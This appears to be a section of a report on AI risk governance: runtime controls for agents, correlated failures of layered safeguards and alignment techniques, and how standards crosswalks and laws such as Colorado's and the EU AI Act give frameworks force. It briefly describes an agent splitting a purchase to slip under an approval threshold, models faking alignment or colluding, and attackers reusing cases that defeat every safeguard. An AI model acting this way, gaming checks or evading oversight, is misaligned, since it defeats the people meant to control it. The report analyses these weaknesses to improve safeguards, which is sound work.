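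3. Judge whether software can enforce the control while the agent is running.
4. Assign the control to one or more of four layers, which are governance objectives, the system's design, checks at runtime, and assurance (audits and monitoring). Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person.
5. Specify the evidence and the accountable owner.

Koch's example is an agent that buys goods for a company. One rule is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. In the seven-part form, the agent ($a$) may create a purchase order ($x$) against a vendor record ($r$) if the vendor is on the approved list ($\phi$). The control, which an engineer could program in an afternoon, allows or denies the order ($\delta$), leaves a signed record ($\epsilon$), and belongs to the procurement department ($o$).

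The runtime check works because the software has all the information it needs before the order goes out, and the rule leaves almost no room for interpretation. Runtime checks are also most useful where a mistake would be hard to undo. Koch puts human approval for purchases above €5,000 in the same group, along with limits on which systems the agent can use. Good design makes the checks easier, because an agent with only purchasing tools and narrow credentials can take fewer actions.

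The company also wants its ranking of suppliers to be fair, explainable and open to challenge, and Koch does not think a runtime rule can capture that. He says the same about requirements on proportionality, human acceptability and societal impact. An engineer could write a rule that no supplier may receive more than 40% of orders, but that is a much narrower requirement and might be unfair to the best supplier. Koch instead leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

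Even a precise rule can lose part of its meaning when it is turned into a control. An agent that needs approval for purchases above €5,000 could split a €9,000 purchase into two orders of €4,500, and a check that looks at one order at a time would pass both. Koch therefore asks whether a control takes account of earlier actions and whether it preserves the meaning of the original objective. He has not tested the method on deployed agents.

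### Independent and shared failures

Several imperfect safeguards can together let through far fewer harmful cases than any one of them alone. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases, and harm occurs only if all three miss. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful cases defeat all three, perhaps because the safeguards use the same underlying model and it understands a certain language badly. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so tests of each one separately would look exactly the same as before. If $m$ is each safeguard's overall miss rate, $c$ is the share of cases that defeats all of them, and the safeguards fail independently on the remaining cases, the share that gets through is

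$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^3.$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $c = 0.02$, this is about 2.05%. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, around 205 get through instead of 10.

The shared cases also change which improvements are worth making.

| Safeguards | Gets through if all failures are independent | Gets through if 2% of cases are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| Four, each missing 10% | 0.01% | 2.00% |
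| Three, each missing 5% | 0.0125% | 2.00% |
| Two missing 10%, plus one missing 30% that fails independently of both | 0.3% | 0.80% |

When safeguards share failures, adding a fourth similar one or halving every safeguard's miss rate barely reduces the harm. Replacing one of the three with a much worse safeguard that fails for different reasons cuts the harm by more than half. Reducing the shared cases from 2% to 1% would also lower the total to about 1.07%.

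Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proved a general version of this result. If a common cause can disable every safeguard, and all we know is that it affects at most a share $\gamma$ of cases, no number of extra layers can guarantee a failure rate below $\gamma$. If we know nothing about how failures overlap, the only guarantee is that the combination fails no more often than its best safeguard, which fails 10% of the time in the example.

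For two safeguards that each miss 10%, Eslamimehr's formula gives a joint miss rate of $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the rate, from 1% when failures are independent to 2.8%. If designers choose one safeguard to catch what the other misses, the correlation can be negative and the joint miss rate can fall below 1%.

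There are good reasons to expect safeguards' failures to be positively correlated. Eslamimehr notes that safeguards can share training data, base models, definitions of what is forbidden, and infrastructure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a similar problem in ordinary software. Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written separately from the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by different AI models. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

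Attackers make shared failures worse because they can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one success at a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, and about a 65% chance at 2.05%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and once they find a case that defeats every safeguard, they can reuse it and share it.

Extra layers can also block more harmless requests. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 2% of them, independently of the others, together they block nearly 6%. Koch warns that people will bypass safety checks that make a system unusable.

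### Whether alignment techniques share failures

The same problem arises inside the model, where developers often combine several alignment techniques to try to make it behave as they intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they always fail together.

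Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods turned out to be very similar. These are learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three are vulnerable to five of the conditions:

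- The model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- Narrow further training, for example on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training when it meets new situations.

The two techniques that use AI supervision are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Using all three techniques may therefore add much less protection than using three that fail independently.

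Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their analysis, debate can expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering is less vulnerable to collusion and the bad effects of narrow training. Both are still vulnerable to bad generalisation, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

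They also rate Scientist AI and iterated amplification as having the fewest failure conditions, though these techniques are very expensive or greatly reduce performance. (In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the results.) Their summary table and text disagree about both techniques. The table doesn't count deception or collusion as failure conditions for iterated amplification, but the text says it may be prone to both. The table marks extreme capabilities as unclear for Scientist AI, while the text counts them as a failure condition. Iterated amplification has two failure conditions in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four according to the text, which makes it the worse of the two by this count.

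Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoning about the techniques, not experiments. It also can't be used to determine the value of $c$, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in ability and yet fail on different occasions. A shared condition only means that each has some chance of failing. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, so a set of similar alignment techniques could still be part of a varied overall system.

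### Layers that must all hold

In the cases discussed so far, harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. But some layers do different jobs, and the system is safe only if all of them succeed. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that agents need three layers of this kind because the information needed for safety becomes available at three different times.

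They use the example of a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot moves, the user layer can check whether the plan follows the instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer needs sensor data to detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. The functional layer can detect a resident stepping into the corridor, and stop the robot, only while the robot is moving. Each layer relies on the one before it. For example, the functional layer can guarantee that the robot avoids collisions only if the operational layer has kept the robot to conditions it can handle.

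This is a good argument against relying on a filter that reads only the plan. The stronger claim, that three layers are structurally necessary, is partly a matter of definition. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could carry out all three checks in turn, but they count such a component as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries. They object to it on the practical ground that outsiders would find it hard to audit. The functional layer mainly concerns physical movement, so it is less clear what it would do for an agent that only uses software.

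Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If nothing is known about how the failures overlap, the chance that all three succeed is at least $0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$. If the failures are independent, it is 0.787, and if they overlap as much as possible, it is 0.90. Shared failures therefore help when every layer must succeed, because fewer cases contain a failure, but they are a serious weakness when the layers back one another up.

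Improving the other layers can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's success rate falls to 0.75, the whole system's success rate can't exceed 0.75, even if the other two layers are perfect.

Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies the user layer's success rate by each later layer's success rate in cases where the earlier layers succeeded. With illustrative values, this is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857$. The 0.830 they present as a guaranteed minimum comes from a formula that overstates safety because it leaves out the chance that all three layers fail together. A second exact formula gives 0.826 for the same probability as the 0.857, so their illustrative inputs can't all be true at once.

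The paper states that none of these numbers can be used to certify a real robot. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods for independent samples don't apply directly. Conditions also drift after deployment, and several layers may rely on the same language model. Each model update requires estimating the probabilities again.

### What theory can and cannot establish

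In theory, backup safeguards can greatly reduce harm if their failures seldom coincide, and a chain of different checks can keep a system safe if every check is reliable. Theory can also rule out some claims, such as that a developer can make a system arbitrarily safe by adding more filters of the same kind.

The theoretical case cannot establish how often its assumptions hold in use. An architecture diagram can't be used to determine whether the shared 2% is 0.01% or 8%. Researchers have started to measure the overlap between real safeguards, but *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda from November, still lists whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough as a key unanswered question. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the wider literature. In *LAAF*, they reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language model applications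 and found that researchers had argued for most of the mechanisms without measuring them.

A developer can at least check for large shared failures by testing the whole system at once. In the example with three safeguards, testing each one separately would give miss rates of about 10%, which multiply to 0.1%. If the developer sent 300 harmful cases through all three together, about six would get through on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to support the 0.1% figure.

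## What comparing the documents shows about guidance and standards

An organisation often has to follow more than one of these documents. A hospital might build its software on AWS, work towards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and have a funder that asks about the AI RMF. Its staff can avoid repeating work by using a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another. However, people can easily infer too much from crosswalks.

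### How to read a crosswalk

Microsoft provided the crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 that appears on NIST's AI resource site (NIST, *Crosswalk Documents*). NIST staff check that each submission reflects the AI RMF accurately, but a listing doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document fully covers the other. INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, and NIST held a workshop on the crosswalk on 28 September 2023 (INCITS/NIST, 2023). The crosswalk refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 because ISO and IEC had not yet published the standard.

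The compilers listed the ISO clauses they considered related to each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Here are six rows from NIST's copy, with the subcategories shortened.

| AI RMF subcategory | Subject | ISO/IEC 42001 clauses listed |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.2 | Training in AI risk management | 7.2 Competence |
| MAP 1.5 | Risk tolerance | 6.1.1 (general clause on risk) |
| MEASURE 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to deployment | B.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring; B.7.4 Quality of data |
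| MEASURE 2.6 | Safety | 8.2 Risk assessment; B.6.2.4 Verification and validation; B.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring; B.6.2.8 Event logs |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Fairness and bias | B.5.4 Impact on individuals and groups; B.5.5 Societal impacts |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Whether to go ahead | B.6.1.3 Responsible design; B.6.2.4 Verification and validation; B.9.2 Processes for responsible use; B.9.3 Objectives for responsible use; B.9.4 Intended use |

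Plain numbers such as 7.2 refer to the main text of the standard. Numbers that start with B refer to Annex B, where ISO gives advice on implementing the controls in Annex A. The two annexes use the same numbering, so B.6.2.4 is advice on control A.6.2.4.

Some matches in the crosswalk are close, such as training with competence, but others are loose. For fairness and bias, it lists only clauses on impact assessment, and a company could write a thoughtful impact assessment without measuring whether its system makes more errors for one group than another. For performance in realistic conditions, the compilers left out the clause on verification and validation, which seems the obvious match. They listed the guidance titled "Communication of incidents" under MEASURE 2.1, which is about documenting test sets and metrics, but not under MANAGE 4.3, which is about communicating incidents.

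Counting matches makes the two documents look more interchangeable than they are, because the same ISO clause can match many subcategories. All 72 subcategories have at least one ISO clause beside them, and all 38 ISO controls have a counterpart in the table. The clause on verification and validation, however, appears beside 12 subcategories, so an organisation could offer a single test report as evidence for all 12.

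*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a more careful method, which NIST uses for cybersecurity and privacy. The compiler first writes down who will use the crosswalk and for what, then chooses which kinds of relationship to record, and then evaluates each pair of provisions. Two provisions may be equivalent or overlap, or one may be a component of the other or a prerequisite for it. According to the paper, many existing crosswalks don't specify the type of relationship, so users have to guess and still need to read both documents. The AI RMF crosswalk is older than this method and doesn't record types of relationship.

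The crosswalks also vary in detail. One from August 2025 on NIST's site matches the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 to whole functions of the AI RMF. For example, it matches "allocating resources" to Govern but doesn't specify a subcategory. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches five ISO controls on resources, including data and staff, to one item in Singapore's AI Verify testing framework.

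These tables don't show how strict the requirements are. Suppose two documents require testing before release. One developer runs 30 tests and another runs 30,000, and neither sees a failure. By the rule of three, the first result supports a failure rate below about 10% and the second a rate below about 0.01%, but a crosswalk would still record the two requirements as a perfect match. The stricter requirement isn't necessarily more effective either, since all 30,000 tests might use the wrong kind of case. A match shows only that two documents cover the same subject, so it isn't evidence that either one changes what developers build.

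### Tracing one AWS practice into the standards

AWS lists ISO/IEC 42001 controls A.6.2.4 (verification and validation) and A.9.3 (objectives for responsible use) beside its practice on trade-offs between release criteria, but does not explain how the practice relates to either control.

The crosswalk places the guidance for control A.6.2.4 beside 12 AI RMF subcategories and the guidance for control A.9.3 beside 7. Only MANAGE 1.1, on whether to go ahead with an AI system, appears beside both. Within the Measure function, MEASURE 2.6 is probably the nearest match for a safety criterion, because it involves comparing a system's remaining risk with a limit.

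Suppose the hospital considers removing patients' ages from the messages its system sorts, to protect their privacy. The system misfiles 0.8 urgent messages in 1,000 with the ages and 3 in 1,000 without them, so removing the ages would push the error rate above the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000.

If the team follows only MEASURE 2.6, it can keep the ages and meet the tolerance without weighing the harm to privacy. NIST covers privacy separately in MEASURE 2.10, where it asks the organisation to examine and document the risk. NIST discusses tradeoffs in the framework's main text, but none of the Measure subcategories includes comparing one harm with another. The AWS practice focuses on that comparison and also covers conflicts between reducing harms and keeping a system's benefits.

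If the team follows only the AWS practice, it must address the conflict but can do so by changing the limit. AWS invites teams to reconsider their thresholds, so the hospital could raise the limit to 5 in 1,000, record that it considers privacy more important, and remove the ages. Under MEASURE 2.6, that design would exceed the hospital's tolerance, and management would have to change the tolerance openly or reject the design. The AWS practice also omits the other parts of MEASURE 2.6, including regular re-evaluation, safe failure and speed of response to failures.

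Similarly, a team that moves from the AWS practice to ISO control A.6.2.4 gains an auditor, and its organisation must justify any decision to leave the control out. But a test report with a separate threshold for each metric would fit the control's subject, verification and validation, even if nobody had considered how the thresholds conflict. A team that moves from the ISO control to the AWS practice gains the matrix of conflicts but loses the obligation, since AWS lets builders skip any practice. In Scarfone and colleagues' terms, the AWS practice supports the ISO control but is not equivalent to it.

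AWS has good reason to warn readers against using the lens as a compliance checklist and to leave them to interpret standards such as ISO 42001 for themselves, because the trace loses so much. But with the clause numbers there, a compliance team could easily collect them into a table and mistakenly mark A.6.2.4 as done wherever engineers had followed the practice.

### Adding instructions to a standard

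Guidance and standards complement each other best when a standard requires an organisation to measure something and the guidance explains how. Under MEASURE 2.6, the hospital must demonstrate that its system is safe. The Australian notes on repeated tests help it do this when the system gives different answers to the same message, and the AWS practice helps when two criteria conflict. The standards add things a design team can't easily provide for itself, such as a risk tolerance that managers set outside the project and audits that continue after the original team has moved on.

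Barrett, Newman and colleagues, who work at or with the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models. The profile combines guidance and standards. It keeps the AI RMF's subcategories, adds guidance under them, and marks some steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it.

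| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | What the Berkeley profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Document roles and responsibilities | Take on the tasks for which the organisation has the necessary information or ability, or far more of it than others |
| MAP 1.5 | Determine and document risk tolerances | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| MAP 5.1 | Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact | Consider catastrophic harm, for example from the same error in many important settings at once |
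| MEASURE 1.1 | Choose metrics, starting with the most significant risks | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether development or deployment should proceed | Check the other priority steps before each major stage or investment |

The additions are more demanding than the originals. An organisation could satisfy NIST's wording of MAP 1.5 by documenting a reckless risk tolerance, whereas Barrett and colleagues want the threshold to rule out unacceptable risks. In support, they cite the AI RMF's main text, where NIST recommends that development and deployment stop safely if, for example, "catastrophic risks are present". This is one of the firmest statements in the framework, but a crosswalk built from subcategories omits it because it is not a subcategory.

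Barrett and colleagues still leave developers to decide which risks are unacceptable and how to measure them. They also tried out draft guidance on models that companies had already released, which can show whether people are able to apply the guidance but not what a developer would have built differently by following it.

### Risk tolerance and company thresholds

Some AI companies have written thresholds of their own in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international standards, mainly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, at each step of risk management. The researchers chose these five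 frameworks because they were among the most established, without judging their quality. The memo also draws on standards for product safety and medical devices, but leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers the running of a whole organisation.

Under the ISO standards, an organisation decides how to define and measure the likelihood and consequences of harm. The companies instead mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and describe them in words. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies seldom explained why they had chosen a threshold or how a test result translated into a level of risk. Anthropic was more explicit than most, explaining that it had based its levels loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials.

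If a model answers 70% of the questions on a test about laboratory work with viruses, a company's framework might require extra safeguards. Under ISO 31000, the company would also estimate how likely someone is to use the model to cause an outbreak, and how many people would fall ill. To do that, it would have to guess how many people would try, what else they would need and how often they would fail. Companies therefore have a reason to use capability thresholds, which they can at least test. But unless those thresholds are linked to likelihood and severity, nobody can tell whether a "high" level for biology represents the same risk as a "high" level for cyberattacks.

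Aviation offers an example of a quantitative limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite an accepted rate of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

Standards and company frameworks also differ on which risks to consider. ISO describes a process for finding risks, while the companies mostly start from a fixed list. At the time of the memo, OpenAI's framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Organisations following MEASURE 3.2 of NIST's AI RMF consider how to track risks that are hard to measure. A slow loss of people's ability to check an AI system's work could fall outside OpenAI's framework and inside NIST's, even though both documents cover "risk identification" and a crosswalk might match them.

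The companies are ahead of the general standards in other areas. Some use early signs of a dangerous capability to trigger deeper testing, which the standards rarely mention. Some have channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. Their safeguards, such as staged release, are also more specific to AI. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is slow compared with AI development.

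Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards' more systematic process with the companies' specific measures. That seems sensible, but their evidence is the published text of the frameworks. A company may do less than it has promised or, as they acknowledge, more internally than it discloses.

### Who is responsible for a general-purpose model

The work is harder to divide when a model is general-purpose, because its developer doesn't know everything customers will use it for, and customers know little about how it was trained. The AWS lens leaves out the design of such models, while the Berkeley profile doesn't provide all the guidance a particular application needs. A hospital that builds on someone else's model may therefore need both kinds of document, and it still has to find out what the developer did.

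ISO/IEC 42001 has separate controls for allocating responsibilities, suppliers and customers, and the crosswalk matches these to AI RMF subcategories on other companies' data and systems. But an organisation can satisfy "allocating responsibilities" by giving a task to a supplier that lacks the information to do it. A match can also be uninformative. For example, the crosswalk pairs MANAGE 3.2, on monitoring models that someone else has trained, with "Tooling resources" and "Operation and monitoring", titles that could equally describe maintaining ordinary software.

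Barrett and colleagues instead assign a task to whoever has the knowledge or ability to do it. In the hospital's case, the developer would check whether the model produces dangerous medical advice in general, and the hospital would check whether it sorts that hospital's messages correctly. Nobody is clearly responsible for a failure that depends on both, such as a model that handles Portuguese well in general but misunderstands how elderly Portuguese speakers describe chest pain. Each side could reasonably think the other was better able to find it. The Australian technical standard avoids this gap by keeping the agency accountable no matter who built the system, although an agency may struggle to test what its supplier will not reveal.

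### Reconciling the standards with a law

Adding a law to the comparison creates differences that better matching can't remove. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, August 2026) aims to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF with the EU AI Act, a binding law that places stricter duties on AI systems for certain listed purposes. Dhiman extracted principles, roles, types of control and kinds of evidence from the three texts, matched them, and sorted the results into eight areas, such as data quality, human oversight and monitoring. An organisation could then keep one set of controls and records for all three. The paper also compares the documents on five levels: their purpose, whom or what they govern, how they treat risk, which controls they contain, and what evidence they produce.

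Dhiman found that all three documents cover a system's whole life, centre on managing risk, and deal with documentation, human oversight and other companies' components. He mainly criticises ordinary crosswalks for hiding differences in what the documents govern. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation, while most of the Act's duties concern particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A company with a sound management system can therefore still have a credit-scoring model that breaks the law.

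The documents also define risk differently. Credit scoring is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so a bank's system is legally high-risk even if the bank tests it under the AI RMF and finds little remaining risk. A system can also be missing from the list but do a lot of damage where it is used. Dhiman recommends recording the legal and measured results separately. This is better than averaging them because the bank needs the legal result to know its duties and the measured one to know whether customers are likely to be harmed.

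The taxonomy has one author, Dhiman, and is based on reading documents and on two invented examples, a credit-scoring system and a tool that prioritises medical scans. Dhiman proposes testing it on real systems by measuring how much duplicated work it removes and how many gaps it finds. That test would be useful to compliance departments, but it would not measure outcomes such as whether fewer people are wrongly refused loans.

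### More than 2,200 proposed mitigations

Researchers at MIT have compared far more documents in less depth. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks and found that the frameworks were fragmented and used terms inconsistently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current database, *AI Risk Mitigations*, has 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents, about half of which date from 2025.

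The team screened more than 12,000 records from academic databases and consulted 104 experts, whose suggestions added another 90 documents. Each document had to contain a structured list or framework of mitigations that applied across sectors. The researchers then classified each mitigation by its aim, the risk it addressed, who should carry it out and at what stage, among other things. They used a language model to help with the classification and checked its output against human reviewers' classifications.

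The database is useful for finding ideas and identifying subjects that few documents cover. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that it shows what people propose, not what organisations use or what works. How often a mitigation appears is poor evidence of its value, because document writers borrow from one another. If 20 frameworks recommend red teaming, they may have taken the idea from the same two or three sources. The total of 2,206 also depends on how finely each document divides its advice.

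The team left out documents about a single sector, which excluded medical device and aviation standards, whose long records of use are more likely to show which measures work. That was reasonable for a general catalogue, but it means the catalogue leans towards newer and less tested advice.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (July 2026), a paper on AI audits, describes a related problem with MIT's catalogue of AI risks. It calls the catalogue "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it" because the catalogue doesn't show how to measure any of the risks. An auditor who looks up "unfair discrimination" there still needs to choose a population, a metric, a test and a limit.

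### Two views of flexible standards

NIST (2023) presents the AI RMF's flexibility as an advantage because organisations of any size and in any sector can adapt it. A clinic with two IT staff and a bank with its own AI laboratory can use the same four functions. Some scholars go further and argue that leaving risk management to companies is the only realistic strategy, because companies have far more expertise and resources than governments. Officials without that expertise could require the wrong test, and developers would then spend their time working to pass it.

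A Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes the opposite view. It accepts that companies' expertise is necessary but argues that it is not enough, because companies lack independence when they monitor themselves and their internal routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. Even when each company reduces the hazards in its own component, total harm may not fall. The essay's example is a chatbot that has filters against forbidden content but whose safety training becomes less effective over long conversations. The developer can truthfully report that it added a safeguard, while a distressed user who talks for hours may get little protection from it. The essay recommends that outside experts help decide where and how to reduce risks.

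Both sides have a point, partly because they often mean different kinds of flexibility. A standard can set the required result but leave the method open. Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures works roughly this way, since a manufacturer can choose among designs that keep the failure rate low enough. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 let the organisation decide both the method and what result is acceptable. Leaving the method open makes a standard easier to adapt to different settings, but an organisation is more likely to comply without being safe when it can also decide what result is acceptable.

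Setting a required result is practical only when people agree on what to measure and can collect enough data. A medical body could probably set a maximum rate of misfiled urgent messages, because doctors can say which messages were urgent and hospitals handle plenty of them. A single limit would be much harder to set for a general-purpose model that writes poems, edits code and answers medical questions, and a limit for each use would miss uses that nobody had foreseen. Even in the hospital, the limit would apply only to the sorting system, and patients could still be harmed if nurses were too busy to read the messages it had correctly marked as urgent.

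## How law, procurement and supervision give the documents force

Organisations can ignore the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 unless a law, a contract or a regulator gives them a reason to follow them. Such reasons mostly take four forms. A legislature can offer a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, or tell regulators to presume that a company following a particular standard has met the law. A government department can make certain practices a condition of its contracts. And a supervisor, such as an agency that examines banks, can publish what it expects of the firms it oversees. (Governments can also regulate directly, as New York City does with bias audits for hiring tools and national regulators do with medical devices and vehicles.)

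A presumption helps a company more than a defence does. If a regulator accuses a lender of using a discriminatory system, the regulator must produce evidence to overcome a presumption in the lender's favour, but a lender that has only a defence must prove that it qualifies for it.

### Colorado's defence and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) named both documents in its act on high-risk AI systems, those that play a substantial part in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring. The act required developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination.

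Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, and of factors such as the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. Every year they had to assess the system's impact and check that it was not discriminating. A deployer that did all this, and gave consumers the required notices and a chance to appeal, was presumed to have taken reasonable care.

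The defence was for companies that had broken the law and then put things right. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a company that wanted to use the defence had to prove two things:

- It had found and corrected the violation through feedback it encouraged, red teaming or an internal review.
- It otherwise complied with the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

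An employer with 200 staff might use an AI system to rank job applicants, discover through its own testing that the system marks down graduates of women's colleges, and fix it. If the attorney general sued over the earlier rankings, the employer could produce the test report, the record of the fix and its evidence of compliance with the two frameworks in its defence. If the employer had learned of the problem only from a newspaper, the defence would probably fail, however good its paperwork.

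Compliance with the frameworks would have been hard to judge. A deployer could have used either document for its risk programme, but legislators joined the two with "and" in the defence, so read literally, it required compliance with both. Compliance with the AI RMF would have been especially hard to prove because nobody certifies it. Legislators also referred to the latest version of the AI RMF, so NIST could have changed the terms of the Colorado defence by publishing a revision.

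The defence gave companies some reason to make their systems safer, because to use it they had to find and fix an actual violation. They could qualify for the presumption mostly by producing documents. In an impact assessment, for example, a deployer had to list any metrics it used but did not have to reach a particular result. The act was also narrow. A system that made equally bad decisions about everyone would not have violated it, and neither the defence nor the presumption applied if a rejected applicant sued under another law.

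These duties will never apply, because the governor signed a replacement for the 2024 act on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Legislators had earlier moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general said he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001.

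| | 2024 act | Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge bad outcomes |
| Risk management programme | Required for most deployers | Not required |
| Role of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 | Benchmarks for the programme and part of a defence | None |
| Chance to correct a violation | A defence for companies that also followed a recognised framework | Usually 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, with or without a framework |
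| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's final deployment | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show compliance, for three years after each decision |

Under the new law, a deployer must tell people before it uses an automated system to influence a consequential decision about them. If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

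The attorney general doesn't have to offer the 60 days to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the provision expires in 2030. Complying with the new law is no defence under any other law, so an employer whose system discriminates can still lose a discrimination case even if it sent every notice on time. Courts in such cases must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and contracts that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other are void.

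Colorado's new law mainly encourages notices and record-keeping. Human review can correct individual decisions, but nobody has to test the system, and the main legal reason to test it is the risk of a discrimination claim under older laws. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

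Texas has a defence like Colorado's. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the European Commission's request. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, don't have to use them.

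According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether each published standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, cites it in the *Official Journal of the European Union*. Once a standard is cited, providers that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators presume they have met the requirements it covers. A provider that uses another method has to show that the method satisfies the Act. Neither publication alone nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates the presumption.

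CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards in July. EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management system, so it concerns the organisation more than the product. A provider of exam-marking software that follows EN 18286 could be presumed to have suitable procedures for testing and handling complaints, but the presumption would not extend to whether the software marks accurately.

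Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists EN 18286 as in force from 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision in the *Official Journal*. A provider should check the *Journal* before relying on this entry, because the presumption of conformity depends on the standard being cited there.

Other standards are further behind. Drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*, 2026) went to CEN's members for comment only in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC had already adopted "an exceptional package of measures" in October 2025 to speed up the work, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

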